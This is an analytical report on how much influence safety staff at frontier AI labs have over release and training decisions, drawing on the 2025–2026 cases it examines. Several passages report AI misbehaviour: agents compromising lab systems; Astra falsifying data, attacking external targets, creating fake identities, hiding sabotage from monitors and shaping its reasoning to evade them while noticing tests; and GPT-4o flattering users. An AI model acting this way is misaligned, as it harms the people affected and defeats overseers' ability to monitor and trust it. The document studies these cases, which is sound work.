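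Anthropic spreads the power more widely. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the current policy, if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

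The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave it the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The Trust has no vote on other shareholder matters, so most of its influence comes through the directors it chooses. Before Anthropic published the details, a critic argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. The prospectus partly confirms this. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If the Trust tried to stop a release that both the founders and these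 employees wanted, it would probably lose. But the founders seem to need the employees' support, which gives staff unusual collective power in such a dispute.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold. The framework is less specific than OpenAI's about who makes the final decision.

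Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they would see much of what its own risk assessors see. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will do this on its own but wants its other pacing proposals to apply to the whole industry. Embedded evaluators could hear objections before a decision is made, whereas most outside testers see only a nearly finished model. Their value would depend on what they may publish, because Anthropic could cut evidence from their reports, as it did with METR's, unless its agreement with them prevented this.

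### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 was its first in response to safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Rodriguez writes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because it found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI describes a different order of events and distinguishes two measures.

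On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) links this pause to the Hugging Face incident.

Later, on 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that the Astra model might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and moved work on Astra into more secure systems. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, so this hold was separate from the two-week pause. OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra findings as reasons for slowing down.

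Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This doesn't contradict the company's statement that the two-week pause followed the incident, because the remark was about the safeguards, not the pause.

OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company also did not say in its announcement whether safety staff had asked for the pause. Staff may have persuaded the executives, or the executives may have needed no persuading after a public attack by their own model.

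The rules that safety staff had written earlier probably helped. Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. David Robinson, who later resigned, says in an essay quoted by Mowshowitz that he led the drafting. A rule like this gives staff a written commitment to cite when a launch date is close. But OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

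The restrictions on Astra slowed OpenAI's research less than they might appear to. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question:

0.85 × 59.2% × Astra's share = 17.2% × (1 − Astra's share)

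Astra's share = 25%

The total therefore fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power will shift to other uses when new controls block one. Pausing work on one dangerous model gives people time to secure it, but the lab can keep improving its other models unless the pause covers them too.

The earlier measures were more disruptive. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July and that most Astra-class computing until 6 August went to testing security improvements. The 20% overhead of its new monitoring applies only to the monitored work.

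*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a later statement from OpenAI that the company had been training a new and much stronger internal model since 28 August. If this was the run OpenAI had put on hold, the hold ended within ten days of the August announcement.

### Anthropic's delay of Mythos

Anthropic also delayed its Mythos model over concerns about hacking. The company released a safer version in June 2026, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei later listed the delay among the things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost.

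The main facts come from the company. Penn's remark and Amodei's list leave out which staff raised concerns, what they asked for, and whether anyone opposed them. The cost is also uncertain. Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing power had exceeded supply, so it might not have been able to serve many Mythos customers in the spring anyway. A delay can also give a company time to improve the product or build demand.

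Even so, Anthropic had a strong model it could have sold, and it accepted the risk that a rival would release something comparable first. The delay is reasonable evidence that concerns about misuse affected its plans, but weaker evidence that safety staff could have forced a delay on executives who didn't want one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them, agreed with their mistakes and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

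In a review published that May, OpenAI said that before release, the new version had done well on standard tests and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none had specifically identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

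The testers don't appear to have asked for a delay, so OpenAI probably didn't overrule a formal objection. The case shows how a company can favor a precise measurement over a vague concern even when the concern is right. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which it thought had probably made the model more eager to please. Users in the trial then favored the same quality, so the measurement was part of the problem.

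OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from people's impressions. It also promised to test for flattery. The company had overridden the concern before the release and changed its process only afterwards, so the people who used the model in between were exposed to the problem.

### The release of Astra

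OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after two outside organisations tested whether it would misbehave. Rodriguez says OpenAI went ahead even though the testers had warned that they couldn't judge the model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a narrower version of their warning.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier model Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. This conclusion covered only Apollo's own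 results, not the whole release.

Britain's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some cases, Astra created fake identities to get malicious code accepted. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behaviour occurred because Astra suspected that the targets were simulated. In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

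Neither organisation asked for the release to be delayed in its section of the system card. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the US government had also tested Astra and asked for no changes, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. OpenAI's framework gave the final decision to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had chosen.

OpenAI argued for the release by saying that Astra behaved better than Sol, which customers were already using. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and a monitor reported 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI also put decoy targets in some of the hardest challenges from the test behind the Hugging Face attack. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The company added monitoring for bad behaviour whenever Astra used tools for a customer.

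OpenAI's own results also gave reasons for caution. Astra was much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors rely on. When OpenAI asked the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra could also sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI acknowledged it might soon lose much of its confidence in these monitors if later models continued the trend.

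*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the perfect score on the decoys is alarming, because a model that had learned when it would be caught would get the same score. It says a fall of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring. One reader objected that the paper would have called any result bad news. On the coding tasks, serious violations fell by 53%, which is within that range, and by about 57% among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better in ordinary work, but it is little evidence of what Astra would do if it had a strong reason to deceive people and expected to get away with it.

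Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to add that the lack of observed failures did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings. Outside testers had given OpenAI much the same warning before the release.

There have been other cases like Astra. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute had been unable to verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that they did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under similar conditions. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in the model, but thought it could learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments, as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Outside testers can report that they need more time, but they had no power to insist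 on it in any of these cases.

### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

A company can also weaken its safety staff by breaking up their teams. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research so that more people would share responsibility for safety. Leike said safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

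Fortune reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down a safety team's requests for computing power despite its public pledge to provide it. This is the clearest public case of a company refusing a request from its safety staff. OpenAI may have thought other work was more urgent or that the team was using its computing power badly.

OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence. The company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team promoted OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. One version of TechCrunch's report, quoted by Ftrain, describes its job as communicating the mission to the public and employees. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that a spokesperson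 said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles but couldn't say where. OpenAI probably lost some internal advocacy, but there is little sign that it lost technical safety research.

A third case is still in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. They disagree about whether this still counts as a Preparedness team.

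The change could help or hurt. Specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems earlier, and their warnings are harder to ignore than those from a separate team. But they may also feel more pressure to meet a launch date, and someone still has to assess the risks as a whole. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra a week or so after the reported change, so the company could still act on a serious finding. But the tests and rules behind that decision came from the old arrangement, so it doesn't show that the new one works well.

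To tell whether a reorganisation has reduced safety work, outsiders would need to know how many people still do the same work, how much computing power they have, and whether they still report to someone who can delay a launch. OpenAI has named the person Preparedness's risk leads report to, which answers part of the last question.

### Why these cases do not give a success rate

The table sets out what is publicly known about each decision.

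| Decision | What staff or testers found | What they asked for | Who decided | Result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, 2026 | Agents had compromised OpenAI's research systems | Unknown | Unnamed OpenAI leaders | Two-week pause, with the largest run held for longer | OpenAI |
| Mythos delay, 2026 | The model was very capable at hacking | Unknown | Unnamed Anthropic leaders | A safer version in June | Axios and Amodei |
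| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Its behaviour felt slightly off | No known request for a delay | Unnamed OpenAI leaders | Release, then withdrawal from the third day | OpenAI |
| Astra release, 2026 | Apollo's tests were inconclusive, and the AI Security Institute saw attacks in simulations | No request in the system card | Altman or someone he chose | Release with extra monitoring | OpenAI |
| Superalignment, 2024 | The team lacked computing power | More computing power | Unnamed OpenAI leaders | Refusal, then closure | Fortune and Leike |
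| Mission Alignment, 2026 | No known safety finding | Unknown | Unnamed OpenAI leaders | Staff moved to other teams | Platformer |

The wins and losses in this table don't show how often safety staff succeed, because most disputes over safety probably never become public. Nobody writes an article when an engineer asks for another week of tests and gets it, and if a manager talks the engineer out of asking, there may be no record even inside the company.

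Two imaginary labs show how misleading the public cases can be. Safety staff at each lab raise 100 serious objections in a year:

- The first lab accepts 80 of them but rarely mentions it, so outsiders hear about only 5% of these, or four. Its staff feel free to complain, and they make public 20% of the 20 objections that the lab rejects, which is also four.
- The second lab accepts only 20 but likes to advertise its caution, so outsiders hear about 20% of these, or four. Its staff are afraid to talk, and they make public 5% of the 80 rejections, which is again four.

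Two labs could each have four publicly known wins and four known losses even if one accepted four times as many objections as the other. So the large number of OpenAI cases here doesn't establish that OpenAI overrules its safety staff more often than its rivals do. Journalists cover the company closely, many former employees talk publicly, and OpenAI itself published much of the evidence against its decisions on GPT-4o and Astra.

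The motives behind a decision are also hard to separate. OpenAI had to secure its systems after the July attack to protect its reputation and research, whatever its safety staff wanted. A delay is better evidence of safety staff's influence if they asked for it before any public embarrassment, executives had planned to go ahead, and waiting cost the company sales. No case in the table clearly meets all three conditions.

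A log of objections would make it possible to calculate a rate. For each one, the company would record:

- the date, the model, and the role of the person who objected
- the evidence, and how serious that person thought the risk was
- what they asked for, such as more tests, a new safeguard or a delay
- who decided, what they decided and why
- what happened afterwards, including any harm

Staff would have to file the objection before the decision, because people remember their doubts differently once they know how things turned out. The basic calculation is then simple:

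success rate = objections that got what they asked for / all objections

A company should report partial successes separately, because if a team asks for a month of tests and gets a week, recording the result as a win or a loss hides most of what happened. The company should also report separately how often serious objections succeed. Otherwise, it could raise its overall success rate by accepting many trivial requests and rejecting the few that would delay a launch.

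A high win rate for safety staff could also be a bad sign. Staff who expect to lose may stop objecting, so a lab that ignores its safety staff could end up with a short log of minor disputes that they mostly won. Employees could be asked in an anonymous survey how often they had kept a serious concern to themselves, and why.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of several ways it had fallen short of its scaling policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

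An outside auditor could read such records in confidence and publish only the totals, perhaps after six months, so that competitors learned nothing useful about new models. The auditor would also need a way to hear from staff directly, because a company can omit objections from its log as easily as from a system card.

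## What current and former lab employees report about their influence

No frontier lab publishes its staff's safety objections, so outsiders rely on what employees say. Social scientists have interviewed people in comparable jobs across the technology industry, but the evidence from frontier labs comes mostly from people who resigned, lost their jobs or signed public letters.

### Interviews with ethics staff

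For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted mainly under outside pressure, particularly after bad press. It was often unclear who was accountable for a problem, and companies gave staff little reward for preventing one.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people with similar jobs for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found three main obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics work had to compete with launch deadlines. Managers judged progress by numbers, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to do their work. People who raised concerns therefore took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised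 groups.

In another 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their ethical concerns resolved, which suggests that ethics specialists' difficulties may not come only from having unusually weak positions.

Safety staff at the frontier labs share some of these problems. They mostly advise the executives who make the decisions, launches come every few weeks, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. But they have advantages that the ethics staff lacked. Their chief executives publicly agree that the risks are serious, rival labs compete to hire safety staff, and they can often express a danger as a test score. The study by Ali and colleagues also predates the written safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic, which staff can cite in an argument.

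None of the studies used a random sample, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. So the studies are better evidence of how staff lose arguments than of how often they do.

### Three people who left Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he was well placed to see safety decisions, but he gave no example of one that went wrong. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called his farewell "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma also wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic. The company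 told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been in charge of all its safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected specifically to its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertisers could use this to manipulate them, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the advertisements as a way to keep the service free.

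Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining rather than safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said he had heard executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

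Coxon's account of Anthropic was milder than the headlines. He had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected it to do so later because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he could have missed earlier compromises.

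People at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). These replies make it hard to dismiss Coxon as an outlier on risk. They are weak evidence about the influence of safety staff, since neither Coxon nor his colleagues identified a request that Anthropic had refused.

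Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to about August 2026 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says he grew disturbed by how high the bar was for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He watched the company go from wanting to stay near the frontier without accelerating it to actively pursuing AI that improves itself.

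Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that he thinks Anthropic dropped because of competition. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It also reversed its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement in which a company does not keep a customer's requests and answers. Stored records can help a company find misuse, but many businesses do not want theirs kept.

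Outsiders already knew about both decisions, so Zarkesh adds only a view of the motives. Anthropic had defended the change to its pause policy by pointing to less careful rivals.

Zarkesh thinks this kind of argument distorts people's judgement. The more Anthropic's staff trust their rivals, the harder it is to justify racing them, which gives staff a reason to keep distrusting them. Coxon also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. Their agreement is useful evidence, but the two accounts may not be independent, because Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's interview and after hundreds of conversations with people in the field.

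He also credits Anthropic with making real sacrifices by delaying its next frontier pretraining run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, and bringing in outside evaluators. Safety staff or leaders' own concerns must have some influence at a company that does these things, even if competition usually has more.

### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw its safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew the company's safety process better than most of its critics. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Robinson is less worried about human extinction than Coxon or Hubinger. Robinson complains that OpenAI handles ordinary engineering risks badly.

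On hiring, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. He also objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Voice of Sikkim reports that he thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

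Other insiders disagree about that practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping to spread the idea because it gave companies an excuse to be sloppy. An OpenAI researcher who writes as roon called it a massive success because the industry learned through it that further scaling might be too dangerous. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, accepted the core of Robinson's criticism and said that practices from a year ago could no longer prevent serious incidents.

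OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. On 28 September, five days before The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, the company had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and been more deceptive. OpenAI evidently does sometimes cancel a launch because of bad test results. This doesn't refute Robinson, whose criticism is about how the company prevents problems before the final tests.

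### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was on its safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact while it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

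The dispute began with a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for its source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected the three researchers of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

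The researchers say they had warned colleagues for months about designs that would make models harder to monitor. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything. The three said in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

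OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's rules on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that safety debates there were often highly critical. They agreed with the researchers that the industry must keep its models' reasoning readable, and promised to bring in outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints their statement.

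Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it found them troublesome. A good test would be to compare their treatment with that of people who committed similar breaches but had not criticised the company. Outsiders can't make that comparison without the evidence from the investigation, which OpenAI has not released because it generally keeps employment matters private.

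Korbak's earlier posts support OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least for a time. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes him writing before his dismissal that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. But the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly, whatever the reason for them. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can only stay safe by avoiding all such conversations.

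OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on its Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Which claims concern actual decisions

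People who leave a lab often combine what they saw with what they expect to happen. The table separates the two.

| Person | What they report from experience | Their wider judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Pressure to set values aside, without an example | The world faces several connected crises |
| Coxon | Private fear among senior staff, but no safety compromise at Anthropic | Racing will force labs to cut corners |
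| Zarkesh | A very high bar for decisions that might let rivals get ahead | Anthropic's overall effect is hard to justify |
| Robinson | No colleagues known to him from aviation or nuclear safety | OpenAI's culture is not careful enough |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Warnings about designs that are harder to monitor, followed by dismissal | Staff will be afraid to speak |

The first-hand reports are mostly about pressure, culture and hiring. Only the three dismissed researchers describe both an objection they raised and what the company then did to them, and OpenAI denies that the two were connected. None of the reports in the table includes a request to delay a particular model.

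The wider judgements are weaker evidence about influence, because working at a lab doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, expects bottlenecks that take years to solve and doubts there will be a sudden intelligence explosion. If he is right, the leavers could be wrong about extinction, but their accounts of how their employers make decisions could still be accurate.

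### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. As thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wanted the option to slow this research but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

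A copy of the list from that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The number of signatories later rose to almost 1,400, which Wang guessed was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Anthropic's figures fit that guess. The company had about 5,300 employees in November, so its 533 signatories would be about 10% of its staff, or more if it had fewer employees in July.

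The signatories' public comments are rare testimony from employees who stayed at their labs. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, said he did not think progress was dangerous yet but had seen the pace push labs to cut corners on safety. Their colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again".

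The signatories disagreed about what to do. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Almost a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may have feared for their jobs, but their employers did not oppose the letter, so many probably wanted to avoid publicity.

Senior managers supported the letter. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, according to the published list. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that both companies endorsed the letter. It is therefore good evidence of widespread concern at the labs, but it does little to show that staff can change a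 policy their leaders want to keep. It also asked Washington to act and imposed no immediate burden on any company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Over the next few months, others took up the idea. In an early September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown later that month, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its base models predict text. Zarkesh calls this an "olive branch", because labs usually guard such figures closely and rivals could use them to agree on a pace.

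The letter may have contributed to these steps, but the Hugging Face attack may have too, and Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. None of the steps is a binding agreement.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, disagreed that labs can only slow down together. He had spent a lot of time talking to Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and described all three as very competitive. He argued that each lab has a "unilateral slowdown button" that would also slow the others. If he is right, the letter let the companies present their own choice as a problem for governments.

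### Shares, secrecy and whistleblower law

Employees who criticise a lab may have a lot to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Kelsey Piper exposed it in Vox. Anthropic also once had secret agreements of this kind, but it has stopped using them and no longer enforces those already signed.

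Shares can affect what people say even without such an agreement. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he still holds some in OpenAI. Anthropic's share sale in November made nearly all its employees millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A public statement that hurts the company now also hurts its author and most of their friends at work financially. This is a reason to give some extra weight to criticism from anyone who still owns shares and to be cautious about their praise.

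Critics have incentives too, since a dramatic resignation can bring publicity and job offers. Robinson acknowledged he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

Confidentiality rules affect which facts become public. Anthropic's October agreement to let METR's staff work inside the company excludes the designs of its models, the same kind of information that OpenAI suspected Korbak and his colleagues of sharing. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect these designs, but the designs also help determine whether anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. Staff who worry about monitoring may therefore be unable to explain why to an outside expert without breaking a rule.

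Whistleblower law protects only some of the disclosures employees might want to make. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated, The Hill reported.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

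- The company has broken SB 53.
- Its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

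Little of the 2026 testimony qualifies for protection under these rules. Coxon trained models, so he probably fell outside the protected group, and the law does not cover a warning posted on X. METR is a non-profit, not a public authority, so what Korbak told it was probably unprotected too. Korbak's warnings to managers might qualify, but he would have to link them to a specific catastrophic danger. Robinson's complaint that nobody hires nuclear engineers would be too general to qualify. An employee with a broad worry about culture can still go to the press, but mostly without legal protection.

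### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

On 8 October 2026, the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs, in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The choice can be set out roughly like this:

net good of working inside = (safety work you do − safety work your replacement would do) − harm from helping the company − good you could do elsewhere

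The two sides disagree about these quantities, which nobody can measure. Bengio's advice is right for someone the lab could easily replace, whose work mostly makes its products more attractive, or who could do similar research at a university or government institute. It is much weaker for someone whose research needs access to an unreleased model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for joining Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, when he left to help design the character of the company's Claude models. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to do things that only a frontier lab can do well, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models. But he says this did not settle whether he should join, because an employee tends to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but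 a particular person's work can have the opposite effect.

Carlsmith accepts many of the arguments against joining Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and is wary of hoping that Anthropic will do good things at a crippling commercial cost. He also worried that working there would limit what he could say. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he needed approval only for writing about his work there. He said that if this arrangement did not work in practice, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

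One reader replied that the post seemed to fully justify not joining, and that Carlsmith could do more good by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith's case also depends on facts that have changed. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause alone and sold shares to the public, which makes sacrifices less likely, although Zarkesh reports that it has made some. Carlsmith was still at Anthropic in July 2026, when he signed the letter on pacing.

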